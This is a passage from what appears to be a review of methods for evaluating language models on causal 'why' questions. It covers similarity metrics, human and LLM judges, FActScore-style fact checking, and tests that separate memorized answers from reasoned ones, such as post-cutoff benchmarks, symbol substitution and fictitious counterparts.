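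In TellMeWhy, the set of questions about short stories, Lal and colleagues compared several such scores with people's ratings of whether the models' answers were valid. BERTScore and BLEURT, another score based on a language model, correlated only weakly with the ratings, and the word-counting scores did worse. Using three reference answers per question instead of one helped only slightly. This may be because people's answers to the same question shared only about a quarter of their words.

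Ho and colleagues designed a score for the step-by-step explanations in WikiWhy. They split the model's explanation and the reference explanation into sentences and count two sentences as a match if their BERTScore is above 0.64. Precision is the share of the model's sentences that match something in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's sentences that the model covers, and F1 combines the two. One version also requires the steps to be in the right order.

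Three students then judged whether each explanation was similar to the reference and whether it was correct. The two judgements correlated strongly (r = 0.82), which Ho and colleagues take as support for scoring explanations by their similarity to a reference. But their score correlated only modestly with the students' similarity ratings (r = 0.35), even though they had used such correlations to choose its settings. Given these two figures alone, the score's correlation with correctness could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.82.

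The results for whole systems show the same weakness. On the version of the score that ignores order, GPT-2 got 0.220 when given the cause to explain, and the pipeline that looked up the cause before GPT-3 explained it got 0.231. But the human raters accepted 10% of GPT-2's explanations and 38.7% of the pipeline's.

In CommonWhy, the similarity scores and the marks for correctness rank the models quite differently. The table covers the half of the questions that are about lesser-known people, places and events.

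| Model | BERTScore (F1) | ROUGE-L | Answers marked correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.375 | 0.318 | 43.83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.323 | 0.257 | 39.20% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0.289 | 0.258 | 67.93% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.242 | 0.223 | 57.09% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.207 | 0.188 | 40.89% |

Gemini has the highest scores on both similarity measures but trails o3 by 24 points on correctness and GPT-5.1 by 13. Length is probably part of the reason, because text with no counterpart in the reference answer lowers the similarity score. GPT-5.1's answers covered the reference answers nearly as well as Gemini's did (a BERTScore recall of 0.424 against 0.476), but far more of their text had no counterpart there (a precision of 0.072 against 0.277).

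Toroghi and colleagues conclude that testers need a language model as judge. The table alone is not enough to show that, because a language model judge gave the marks in its last column. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. It sorts 8,827 short answers into eight classes, from exact matches to contradictions. A language model assigned the labels, and people who relabelled about a fifth of the answers mostly agreed with it. Given two answers from classes of different quality, ROUGE-L scored the better one higher 55% of the time and BERTScore 56%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

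### Paying people to judge

Human raters are the standard against which researchers check everything else, so it matters how far they agree with one another. Raw agreement can mislead. If two raters each accept 90% of answers at random, they will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two raters agreed 90% of the time, κ would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the raters agree only as often as expected by chance.

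For TellMeWhy, three raters judged each answer on a five-point scale, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.81 for validity and 0.88 for grammar. This version of kappa counts neighbouring ratings as partial agreement. The stories are simple and the answers are about eight words long, so these explanations are among the easiest to judge.

A yes/no verdict also hides differences in quality. Ho and colleagues' raters accepted 66% of the explanations GPT-3 wrote when given both cause and effect. When the same raters compared GPT-3's explanations with the stored ones, they preferred the stored one 58% of the time and GPT-3's 8%.

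The main drawback of human marking is cost. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia, which came to $4 per biography. At that price, checking one model's answers to all 15,000 CommonWhy questions would cost $60,000. Short answers would be cheaper to check, but checking seven systems would still be expensive.

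### Using a language model as judge

In CommonWhy, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, judged each answer by comparing it with the stored ones. Toroghi and colleagues don't report checking its verdicts against people's, so how far the CommonWhy scores can be trusted depends on how reliable such judges are elsewhere.

LLM judges have agreed closely with human raters in some tests. In *Beyond Naïve Prompting* (2025), three LLM judges assessed 60 explanations of how background information should change a forecast, and matched the majority vote of human raters on 91.7% to 93.3% of them. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored answers to causal questions from 0 to 3 and gave the same score as an econometrician 90.0% of the time, with a kappa of 0.79. The econometrician was the only human rater in that check and was also the paper's author.

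GPT-4o has a mixed record as a judge of answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) had it mark answers with both a correct and an incorrect answer for reference. It agreed with two human raters 90.2% and 86.0% of the time, while the raters agreed with each other 95.7% of the time. In *RECITE* (2026), GPT-4o had to decide whether two versions of an eligibility criterion were equivalent, which is closer to its task in CommonWhy. Its yes/no verdicts had a kappa of only 0.29 with ten experts. When it scored the same material from 0 to 4, the kappa was 0.69, within the range for pairs of experts. The yes/no kappa is very imprecise (its standard deviation is 0.29) and the subject is specialized, but a yes/no verdict can't show that an answer is nearly equivalent.

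LLM judges seem to do worst when they rate the general quality of an explanation. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three judges rated legal reasoning and agreed with one another much more than three human annotators did, but each judge's ratings correlated only weakly with the human consensus (0.16 to 0.33). Agreement among LLM judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026) found no significant correlation between judges' ratings of explanations and those in a user study. The highest correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.10), which implies only about a dozen items, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship.

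The human ratings that judges are compared with can vary too. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One judge's scores correlated 0.43 to 0.61 with the three experts and 0.03 to 0.07 with the five crowdworkers. Some human preferences are also poor guides to quality. According to *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), people and LLM judges both gave higher ratings to explanations that were longer or harder to read.

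LLM judges tend to be too strict when they compare an answer with a reference. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge compared answers to legal questions with official ones and agreed with people 88.3% of the time. It wrongly rejected 10.8% of all the answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. Judges may be too lenient when they apply general criteria instead. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), all three judges passed more explanations of why computer programs fail than people did.

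The legal figures give a rough idea of what a strict judge could do to the CommonWhy scores. People accepted 72.0% of those legal answers. The judge therefore accepted 85% of the correct ones (61.2 / 72.0) and 3.2% of the wrong ones (0.9 / 28.0). If a judge behaves like this and a fraction t of a model's answers are correct, the reported score s is

s = 0.85t + 0.032(1 − t)

With these error rates, o3's score of about 68% corresponds to a true accuracy, t, of 79%, and Llama's 41% corresponds to 47%. Nobody knows whether GPT-4o made errors at these rates on CommonWhy, but the example shows that a judge can agree with people nearly nine times in ten and still lower a good model's score by about ten points. The order of the models would change only if the judge's error rates differed between them. That is possible, since the judge, GPT-4o, comes from OpenAI, as do o3 and GPT-5.1. Having people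 mark a few hundred answers from each model would answer most of these questions.

### Correct answers that are not on the list

Even a perfect judge of equivalence would reject some correct answers to CommonWhy questions. A model could answer that Choi died in 2006, when An was still a small child. This answer is true and rules out a vote, but it is not equivalent to any of the three stored answers.

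Yotkova and colleagues call an answer "alternative-correct" if it is correct but different from the reference. They had three models answer about 1,000 questions from multiple-choice tests, without the options, and people labelled the replies. Depending on the model, 10% to 24% of the answers were alternative-correct. The share is probably high because questions with only one right answer among the options can have several once the options are removed, but why questions are just as open.

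Yotkova and colleagues' own score, called CAP, shows why comparison with a reference can't solve this. A program turns the reference and the model's answer into full statements, g and p, and a second model estimates whether each one implies the other, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" case). The score is

CAP = 0.85 × D(g→p) + 0.15 × D(p→g)

where D is the probability that the first statement implies the second plus 0.3 times the probability that the relation is neutral. CAP ranked 77.7% of pairs correctly, far better than ROUGE-L or BERTScore. But "An is not a South Korean citizen" and "Choi died when An was a small child" are unrelated, so an ideal model would call both directions neutral. CAP would then be 0.3 however good the answer was. For the three models' alternative-correct answers, the averages were in fact 0.27 to 0.32.

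LLM judges have the same difficulty if they see only the references. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) studied 26 answers that a benchmark marked wrong but that people who looked up the facts judged correct. Judges with only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges with retrieved facts scored them 0.65 to 0.78. Across 624 answers, a yes/no judge with only the references wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66, mostly because the references were incomplete. From a fresh sample, Feng and colleagues estimate that about 30% of the answers the benchmark marked wrong were factually correct.

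These were factoid questions, which normally have fewer correct answers than why questions, so the problem could be worse for explanations. However, most CommonWhy questions come from rules that allow only a few natural reasons, and two annotators searched for other reasons.

Feng and colleagues accept any answer that matches a reference and check the rest against retrieved facts. This cut the average penalty on correct answers from 0.198 with the yes/no judge to 0.082, but raised the average credit for wrong answers from 0.027 to 0.073. For why questions, the judge would also have to decide whether a true fact explains anything. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026) includes a prompt that uses no references and asks the judge whether an explanation is a plausible and meaningful link between two observations. This avoids relying on an incomplete list of references, but every verdict depends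 on the judge's own common sense, which the benchmark is meant to test.

### Right answers that contain false statements

A single verdict on an explanation doesn't show whether everything in it is true. FActScore, which Min and colleagues developed for biographies, measures this by splitting a text into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. The score is the share of them that a chosen source supports:

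f(y) = (1 / |A|) × Σ I[a is supported by C]

Here y is the text, A is the set of its atomic facts, a is one of those facts, and C is the source, such as Wikipedia. I is 1 if the source supports the fact and 0 if not. A model's overall score is the average score of the texts it wrote, excluding cases where it declined to answer.

Suppose a model writes that Aristotle, a pupil of Plato who died in Athens in 322 BC, could not have used a laptop because laptops first went on sale in the 1980s. This contains four atomic facts:

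- Aristotle was a pupil of Plato. (supported)
- Aristotle died in Athens. (not supported, since he died in Chalcis)
- Aristotle died in 322 BC. (supported)
- Laptops first went on sale in the 1980s. (supported)

The FActScore is 3/4, or 75%, although the explanation is correct. Leaving out the place of death would raise it to 100%, and so would writing only that Aristotle was a pupil of Plato, which explains nothing. Min and colleagues point out that the score measures precision and not recall, so a model can raise it by writing less. It also gives every fact the same weight, so a mistake about where Aristotle died lowers the score as much as a mistake about when he died. *FactReasoner* (2025) adds a measure of recall, the number of supported facts in a text relative to a target number.

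When people checked the biographies, ChatGPT's scored 58.3% and those from PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker whose estimates of a model's score were within two percentage points of the human ones.

Toroghi and colleagues calculated FActScores for the CommonWhy answers that GPT-4o had marked correct. They checked each claim against Wikidata and then, if Wikidata didn't support it, against Wikipedia. All the models got modest scores, which were lower for lesser-known entities. The researchers conclude that even correct answers often contain invented facts.

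That is plausible, but an unsupported claim is not necessarily false. When Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims, several were subjective statements or annotation errors, and others were absent from the relevant Wikipedia pages. The problem is worse for the lesser-known half of CommonWhy because Wikidata has fewer statements about those entities. True claims about them are less likely to be supported there, so part of the drop may come from gaps in the sources.

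### Scoring the causal links

FActScore checks statements one at a time and ignores the word "because" that connects them. WhatIfBench, a benchmark from August 2026, scores those connections. Its 220 questions ask what would have followed if something had been different, for example if smartphones had never become widespread. These questions have no single right outcome, so there is no reference answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) instead score how well an answer connects the change to its consequences.

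The PRISM method has GPT-5.4 split each answer into separate claims and connect them with arrows to form a graph. Each arrow has a label such as "cause", "result" or "contrast", and PRISM keeps only the causal ones. GPT-5.4 then checks each remaining arrow against the answer. An arrow passes only if the answer states both claims and makes the causal link between them clear, in the right direction. The process score is the share of arrows that pass.

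A second score uses a list of requirements written for each question, such as staying true to the imagined change, covering the main mechanisms and admitting uncertainty. GPT-5.4 rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each requirement, and the second score is the average rating divided by 10. The final score is the average of the process score and the second score. For example, if six of an answer's eight causal arrows pass, its process score is 75%. If its ratings on five requirements are 7, 6, 8, 5 and 6, its second score is 64% and its final score is 69.5%.

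GPT-5.5 did best of the six models, scoring 65.94% for process, 63.31% for requirements and 64.62% overall. Claude Opus 4.7 came second with 59.11%, and GLM-5.1 was last with 51.99%. The most common fault in weak answers was a causal gap, where they named a consequence without the steps that would lead to it.

Wang and colleagues tested the scoring more thoroughly than most. Answers that only reworded the question scored 6.04%. Asking GPT-5.5 for longer or shorter answers changed its score by less than a point. Replacing GPT-5.4 with Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge left the ranking of the six models unchanged. The final scores correlated with human ratings at 0.83, while the human raters correlated with each other at 0.94.

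The absolute scores are harder to interpret than the ranking. GPT-5.4 both draws and checks the arrows, so an arrow can fail because the answer was vague or because GPT-5.4 misread it. Human auditors found 89% to 92% of the arrows valid. If the rest were misreadings and failed the check, even a flawless answer would get a process score of only about 90%. The judge is also told to choose the lower of two ratings when in doubt, while the models were asked for a careful and direct answer, not for every intermediate step. A prompt designed for causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5 to 67.25%. Wang and colleagues give no score for human answers, so it is unclear how far 64.62% is from what a well-informed person would get.

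The process score also doesn't measure whether a link is true. The judge checks each link only against the answer's own text, so an answer that clearly states a false mechanism can get full marks for it. The list of requirements catches some of these errors because it includes consistency with what is known in the field, but GPT-5.4 has to detect them.

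## Telling a remembered answer from a reasoned one

Grading an explanation shows whether it is correct, but not how the model arrived at it. A model that explains why Aristotle could not have used a laptop may have compared two dates or read the explanation somewhere. The second is quite likely here, because the question is in the title of the paper that introduced StrategyQA, and later papers often quote it.

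### Memorizing, remembering and working out

In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) define memorization as reproducing a sequence of words almost exactly as it appeared in training. Memorization usually works only while the question stays close to its original wording. A model that has memorized a sentence about Aristotle and laptops might fail if the tester asked about Plato's most famous pupil and a portable computer.

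A model can also remember an answer without remembering its exact wording. If its training text states in many ways that computers came long after the ancient Greeks, the model can restate this however the question is phrased. Nwadike and colleagues call this comprehension and illustrate it with a CommonsenseQA question that asks where Sammy might go if he wanted to be where the people were. A model can find the answer, "populated areas", just from the link between "people" and "populated".

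A model works out an answer by combining general knowledge with the facts of the question. In the Aristotle example, it needs the two dates and the rule that nobody can use a thing before it exists. Nwadike and colleagues define reasoning more strictly, as a search through intermediate ideas in which each step and the stopping point depend on what the search has found so far. Few commonsense why questions need a long search, so a more useful test for them is whether the model relied on knowledge that would also help answer other questions.

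Answering a "why" question takes background knowledge, which a model also gets from training. Someone who had never heard of Aristotle or laptops could not answer a question about them by reasoning alone. In the condition for a correct answer, A ∧ K ⇒ E, the background knowledge K can therefore legitimately come from memory, but the link from the fact E to its answer A should not. A good test removes the stored answer and leaves the general knowledge in place. If a test removes both, people will fail it as well, and a drop in a model's score does not show whether its earlier answers were remembered or reasoned.

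In practice, the line between a remembered answer and general knowledge is blurred. A model that has read ten explanations of why some ancient person could not have used some modern device has stored something broader than a single answer but narrower than general knowledge.

### How answers get into training data

Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list four ways test questions reach a model. When developers collect text from the web, they may pick up the benchmark's files, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss the questions. Fine-tuning examples may include items that resemble the test. Some developers may also add test questions on purpose to raise their scores. With why questions, as in WikiWhy, an encyclopaedia article that explains the event can also expose the model to the answer.

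Nwadike and colleagues distinguish contamination with the test questions from contamination with the task, in which the model was trained on thousands of similar questions but not on the test questions themselves. Similarly, a person who has solved 10,000 school mathematics problems may answer the next one by habit, while someone who has solved only three may have to think hard about the fourth.

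One can look for contamination by editing a question and checking whether the answer changes. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) sets out the logic. A model that recalls an answer will tend to repeat it after a small edit that changes the question's meaning, and may fail after a rewording that preserves the meaning. A model that reasons should adjust its answer after the first kind of edit and still answer correctly after the second.

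Reddy M and Karmakar tested six models on 100 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of school and professional knowledge, and on reworded versions of them. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the original questions, 56.4% on paraphrases, and 54.5% on versions that described the question's main subject indirectly instead of naming it. Indirect descriptions are harder to understand, so part of the last drop may have nothing to do with memory. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, was the only model whose score did not fall on either of them.

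They also hid one of the wrong options and asked the models to restore it. On average the models reproduced it word for word 14.2% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the question unless the other options give it away. Their much larger headline figure, that 72.5% of questions showed signs of memorization, also counts cases where a model filled in a word missing from the question, which people can often do with sentences they have never read.

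Checks like these mostly detect memorized wording. They are worse at detecting a remembered explanation, because a model that remembers one can still answer correctly when the question is paraphrased. Researchers who study causal reasoning have therefore tried to write questions whose answers the model cannot have read.

### Events after the training cut-off

The most direct way to tell a remembered answer from a reasoned one is to ask about events after the model's training data ends. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* introduced CausalProbe 2024, a benchmark of 3,461 questions about causes and effects in BBC and Guardian articles from January to April 2024. The four models in the study had training cut-offs between September 2021 and August 2023.

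CausalProbe has three versions. GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the Easy version from articles, in the style of an older collection of questions. For the Hard version, it summarized each article, picked out cause-and-effect pairs, and made up false pairs to serve as wrong options. GPT-4o mini wrote the Multiple-choice version, in which one to four options are correct, so guessing rarely works. The questions come with a short background passage, so a model does not need prior knowledge of the news.

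The table compares the Easy and Hard versions with three older benchmarks. CausalNet is a set of causal questions that ChatGPT wrote.

| Benchmark | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 75.2% | 93.7% | 94.8% | 99.1% |
| e-CARE | 68.4% | 77.8% | 81.4% | 86.1% |
| CausalNet | 67.3% | 85.7% | 89.7% | 93.3% |
| CausalProbe Easy | 61.6% | 71.5% | 73.2% | 75.8% |
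| CausalProbe Hard | 56.5% | 65.2% | 67.1% | 69.2% |

The researchers conclude that the models can do only what they call level-1 causal reasoning, which means retrieving causal knowledge from memory or from the text they are given. Level-2 reasoning would mean deducing causal knowledge that is new to the model. The researchers attribute the lower scores on CausalProbe mainly to how recent its articles are.

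The scores do not support that conclusion very well. Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and Claude all lost more points between COPA and e-CARE, two old benchmarks, than between e-CARE and CausalProbe Easy. All three also did better on CausalNet than on e-CARE, although CausalNet is newer. Every model scored five to seven points lower on CausalProbe Hard than on Easy, although both come from the same articles. These benchmarks clearly differ a great deal in difficulty for reasons other than age. A fairer test would compare CausalProbe with questions written by the same method from articles published before the cut-offs.

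The study's check that its text was new to the models is doubtful too. It looked at the words in each benchmark to which Llama 2 and Llama 3 assigned the lowest probabilities, and took higher values for those words as a sign that the text was new. That seems backwards, since models usually assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The publication dates are better evidence that the articles were new.

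The results on the Multiple-choice version are more favourable to the models than the overall conclusion suggests. All the models struggled to pick out every correct option, but when the researchers also accepted incomplete answers with no wrong options, GPT-3.5 reached about 75% and Claude 3 Opus about 85%. These two models seldom endorsed a false causal claim about events they had never read about.

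Building a test from recent articles guards against memorised answers only in models whose training data ends before the articles were published. Claude 3 Opus could not have been trained on the articles behind CausalProbe, but any model with a cut-off after April 2024 could have been trained on both the articles and the benchmark. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) shows how much this can matter. It asked models to forecast real events whose outcomes were already known. GPT-5.4, which has a cut-off of August 2025, answered 69.2% of 120 questions correctly from memory alone, but scored 52.7% after the questions that opened before its cut-off were removed.

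Those percentages, together with the study's totals, imply 29 correct answers out of 55 on the newer questions and 54 out of 65, or about 83%, on the older ones. The difference is 30 points, with a margin of error of roughly 16, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance, though its size is uncertain. The older questions may have been easier for other reasons, but these were forecasting questions, and a model that has already read about an outcome has an obvious advantage in predicting it.

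Chi and colleagues apply the filter separately to each model, so a question counts only for models whose training data could not have included the outcome. This keeps the comparison fair but removes many questions, leaving fewer than half of the 120 for GPT-5.4. The same rule would exclude every current model from CausalProbe 2024, so the test would have to be rebuilt from new articles.

### Replacing names with symbols

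Another approach is to keep the question but remove the familiar words. Yu and Zhou (2026) did this in *Caliper* with CLadder, a program released by Zhijing Jin and colleagues in 2023 that writes yes/no questions about causes. CLadder turns a small formal model of which things affect which, with probabilities attached, into a short story in English. The correct answer follows from the formal model. The questions cover association, intervention and counterfactuals, which are Pearl's three levels.

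In one CLadder item, some patients are assigned a drug and others are not. Of those not assigned it, 30% have freckles and 18% take all their assigned drugs. Of those assigned it, 29% have freckles and 59% take all their drugs. Will taking all assigned drugs increase the chance of freckles? Something unobserved might affect both who takes the drugs and who has freckles, so comparing takers with non-takers would be misleading. Being assigned the drug, however, affects freckles only through taking it. One can therefore divide the change in freckles by the change in drug-taking:

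(0.29 − 0.30) / (0.59 − 0.18) = −0.01 / 0.41 ≈ −0.02

The result is negative, so the answer is no. But a model could also say no without using the figures, because it has never read that medicines cause freckles.

Caliper is meant to block that second route. It replaces the variables' names with X1, X2 and so on but keeps the numbers and the structure, so a model that does the calculation should still get the answer. This fits the standard well because each CLadder question includes everything needed to solve it.

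Yu and Zhou tested five smaller models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters and nine larger open-weight ones with at least 70 billion. On CLadder's intervention questions, the smaller models' average accuracy fell 7.6 points, from 61.8% to 54.2%, and the larger models' fell 6.7 points, from 64.2% to 57.5%. Drops were bigger for stories about topics on which people have strong expectations. The smaller models' accuracy fell by an average of 21.3 points on stories about vaccines and 12.1 on stories about smoking, while scores on stories about water rose.

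CLadder also has a version that uses invented words for the variables, so it has no familiar content to remove. Switching that version to symbols barely changed the smaller models' average score, which Yu and Zhou take to confirm that familiar words had been helping. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the models already scored near 50% on the invented-word questions and their scores were unlikely to fall much further. One model answered "no" to every intervention question, and another answered "yes" to 92% of them. The association questions have the same problem, since switching to symbols made no difference but the original score was only 50.8%. Yu and Zhou did not run the larger models on the invented-word version.

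The substitution sometimes breaks the question. One item gives the chance that an alarm rings for people who drink coffee (66%) and for people who do not (42%), and asks whether drinking coffee makes it more likely. After the replacement, the figures still describe people who "drink coffee", but the question reads "Will X2 coffee increase the chance of ringing X1?" The reader has to guess that X2 means drinking. In the printed version of the freckles item, freckles are X3 in the figures and X2 in the question, so the question cannot be answered. These examples may be worse than most, because Yu and Zhou chose to print items on which the model's confidence fell sharply. But a few broken items in every hundred would account for part of a seven-point drop.

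The coffee item also does not fit their suggestion that models got the original questions right by using the implausibility of a causal link. Coffee does not make alarms ring, yet when the question used the real words, Qwen2.5-14B answered "yes" with complete confidence, which is correct given the figures.

### What disappears when every noun does

Yu and Zhou report much larger drops on two multiple-choice benchmarks. On CRASS, 274 questions about what would have happened in altered situations, the nine larger models' scores fell by 29.6 points, to 62.0%. On 1,000 questions from e-CARE, they fell by 18.0 points, to 63.0%.

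Neither benchmark comes with a formal model that lists the variables, so Caliper replaces every noun. The e-CARE item in which Tom heats a copper block over a fire shows what this does. By Caliper's rule it becomes:

- Premise: X1 holds a X2 X3 in his X4 and heats it over a X5.
- Option 1: His X6 feel burnt immediately.
- Option 2: The X3 stays the same.

The answer depends on copper being a good conductor of heat, and the new version doesn't identify the object as copper. If X2 were "wooden", his fingers would be safe for some time. A person could no longer reason their way to the first option, but could still guess it from "heats" and "burnt", which may be why the models scored above 50%. CLadder questions can be answered from the numbers whatever the names are, but e-CARE questions depend on the nouns, so removing them stops a model from using its background knowledge as well as any stored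 answer.

Yu and Zhou found that models changed a correct answer to a wrong one more often in items with more nouns. On e-CARE, this happened 20.9% of the time when the rule replaced up to two nouns and 36.9% when it replaced eight or more. They interpret this as a loss of memorized cues, but we would also expect this pattern if each replacement removed information that a careful reader needs.

The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. That matters for CLadder, where the freckles item requires two subtractions and a division. It may also inflate the effect of memory. *The Illusion of Reasoning* (2026) found that the accuracy gap between contaminated and clean questions widens sharply as written reasoning is cut. DeepSeek-R1, which does write out its reasoning, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, 15.7 on CRASS and 15.1 on e-CARE. All three drops are smaller than the averages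 for the nine larger models, although about a fifth of R1's outputs contained no usable answer.

Prompts that asked the smaller models to reason step by step mostly made them do worse. With one well-known prompt, they gave no clear answer in 48.1% of cases, perhaps because they were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). After seeing five solved questions, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% of the symbol versions right, compared with 64.0% of the original questions without examples. So at least one model could do the task without familiar words once examples had shown it what the task was.

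### Fictitious counterparts

A fictitious counterpart of a question replaces real names and numbers with invented ones of the same kind, so the question still makes sense. *MemoReason* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2026) pairs factual tasks with fictitious ones, using the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo program. Each article has 12 questions, which makes 1,200 factual tasks, and ten invented versions of each article give 12,000 fictitious ones.

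Making the invented versions consistent took most of the work. If an article reports 14 casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Dates must stay in order, and ages must be realistic. The researchers wrote such rules for each article and had a program choose numbers that satisfied them. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, and the researchers checked that no such person or place existed. They also softened phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify a real person even under a new name. Fifteen people reviewed the material and corrected almost half of the questions and answers that an AI agent had drafted.

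The model is always given the article. Some questions only require finding a fact in it, while others require arithmetic, reasoning about time, or some other inference. For example, a question about how many years passed between two events requires the same subtraction step in both versions, but the answer differs. Some questions have the same answer after the replacement, and others can't be answered from the article, in which case the model should indicate that.

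All nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on the fictitious reasoning questions whose answers had changed, and each drop was statistically significant. For most models, the drop was largest on inference questions, at around ten points. The largest drop on any question type was 15.7 points, by the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best overall scores, answering 95.67% of the factual tasks correctly and 92.30% of the fictitious ones. The difference is only 3.37 points, but the error rate rose by a factor of 1.78, from 4.33% to 7.70%. On the reasoning questions with changed answers, Claude lost 7.8 points, about as much as the other models.

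When models got fictitious reasoning questions wrong, they were rarely ignoring the article and giving the answer they remembered from the real world. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often a wrong answer to a fictitious question was the correct answer to the original. On reasoning questions, this happened in 1.0% to 3.2% of failures, depending on the model. For Claude, it was 2.01% of 325 failures, or about seven answers. Familiar content helps models, then, but hardly ever by supplying the answer directly.

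It is less clear how it does help. As a baseline, Tighidet and colleagues included questions that only ask for a fact in the article, because these require almost no reasoning. All nine models also did worse on these questions when the answers had changed, six of them significantly. The two GPT-OSS models lost about as many points on them as on the reasoning questions, so their whole drop could come from reading an unfamiliar text, perhaps because an invented name is harder to keep track of. Claude lost only 3.1 points on the baseline questions, so most of its drop does seem to involve reasoning.

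Writing out more reasoning did not close the gap between factual and fictitious accuracy. For GPT-OSS-20B, the gap was 3.10 points at low effort, 4.35 at medium and 4.36 at high. This seems to conflict with the smaller drops that Yu and Zhou found for DeepSeek-R1, but MemoReason supplies readable sentences, so there was less confusion for the reasoning to resolve.

Of the designs so far, this one comes closest to removing only the stored answer. The article supplies the specific facts, and the model's general knowledge still applies. Invented people, unlike false premises about real people, don't contradict anything the model learned in training. Accuracy was lowest when the researchers replaced only about half of the names and numbers, probably because the text then made false statements about things that were still familiar from training.

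MemoReason is a reading test with no why questions, but its method would carry over to them. A tester could ask why Mira Tolen could not have voted for Ostrel Quade, and supply short biographies saying that she was born in 2003 and he took office in 1979. A model can't have read the answer before, but it can still use the rule about voting. A two-line biography would almost give away the reason, so the biographies would need plenty of other facts to make choosing the relevant ones part of the task.

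### Little-known people under the same rules

CommonWhy uses real people, and Toroghi and colleagues apply the same rules to the better-known half and the lesser-known half. A model that relied on stored answers should do much better on the better-known half, but the gap was never more than 4.2 points for the models without database access.

This is reasonable evidence that the models were not reciting answers about the better-known people. It does not show that they reasoned, because a stock reply, such as that the voter was too young, would score equally well on both halves.

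A large gap would have been hard to interpret. A model may fail on a little-known gymnast because it has no stored answer or because it does not know when she was born. Using obscure subjects removes background facts as well as stored answers, though less drastically than replacing every noun does. Adding the stored Wikidata facts to the prompt would show which of the two caused the failure.

### New questions from a program

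CommonWhy and CLadder both use programs to fill in templates, so a tester can generate new questions whenever they are needed. This does not fully solve contamination, because a model that has learned the patterns a program follows can answer its questions without having seen them. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) found this by using CLadder's program to write 9,866 new questions.

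Some of these habits are easy to describe. Many questions about a treatment's effect give two probabilities and ask whether the treatment increases or decreases something. A model can nearly always answer them by comparing the two numbers and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". Questions about collider bias can be answered without the numbers. The answer is always no if the question asks whether one thing affects another, and always yes if it asks whether one thing does not affect the other.

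Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, a simple method that combines the votes of many decision trees, on features of each question such as its length, its first two probabilities and whether it contained words like "overall". The method has no representation of cause and effect, but it answered 87% of the questions correctly, including all of the collider bias ones. Four open-weight language models that had probably not been trained on CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 example questions and above 94% after 16,000.

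CLadder has been public since 2023, and copies are all over the web, so newer models may have had the same practice without anyone intending it. Nwadike and colleagues would call this contamination with the task. Scores have certainly climbed:

| System | Answering at once | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 55.5% | not tested |
| GPT-4 | 71.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.3% | 91.7% |
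| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.4% | 93.5% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | not applicable |

To see whether the strongest models were reasoning, Clarke and colleagues deleted information that a causal analysis needs. Without the description of what affects what, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When the researchers deleted some or all of the probabilities, which should have made the answers impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, removing "hard" from "hard-working" changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

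They conclude that high scores most likely come from models having learned the program's patterns. The single-word result is hard to explain any other way, but the deletions are weaker evidence. When nothing else affects both the treatment and the outcome, comparing the two probabilities is the correct causal method, and a sensible person would do the same unless told of such a factor. General knowledge could also explain some of the success without probabilities, because the stories mostly follow common sense. In the table, however, written reasoning raised the GPT-5 models' scores by 9 to 15 points, which is more than one would expect if they were only reacting to the wording.

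Familiar wording no longer seems to affect scores on CLadder, at least for the best models. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports an early test in which GPT-4 scored 5.34 points lower on the invented-word questions than on the commonsense ones. GPT-5.5 now gets 94% to 95% on every version. Either it does the calculation whatever the words are, or it has learned patterns that do not depend on them, and CLadder alone cannot show which.

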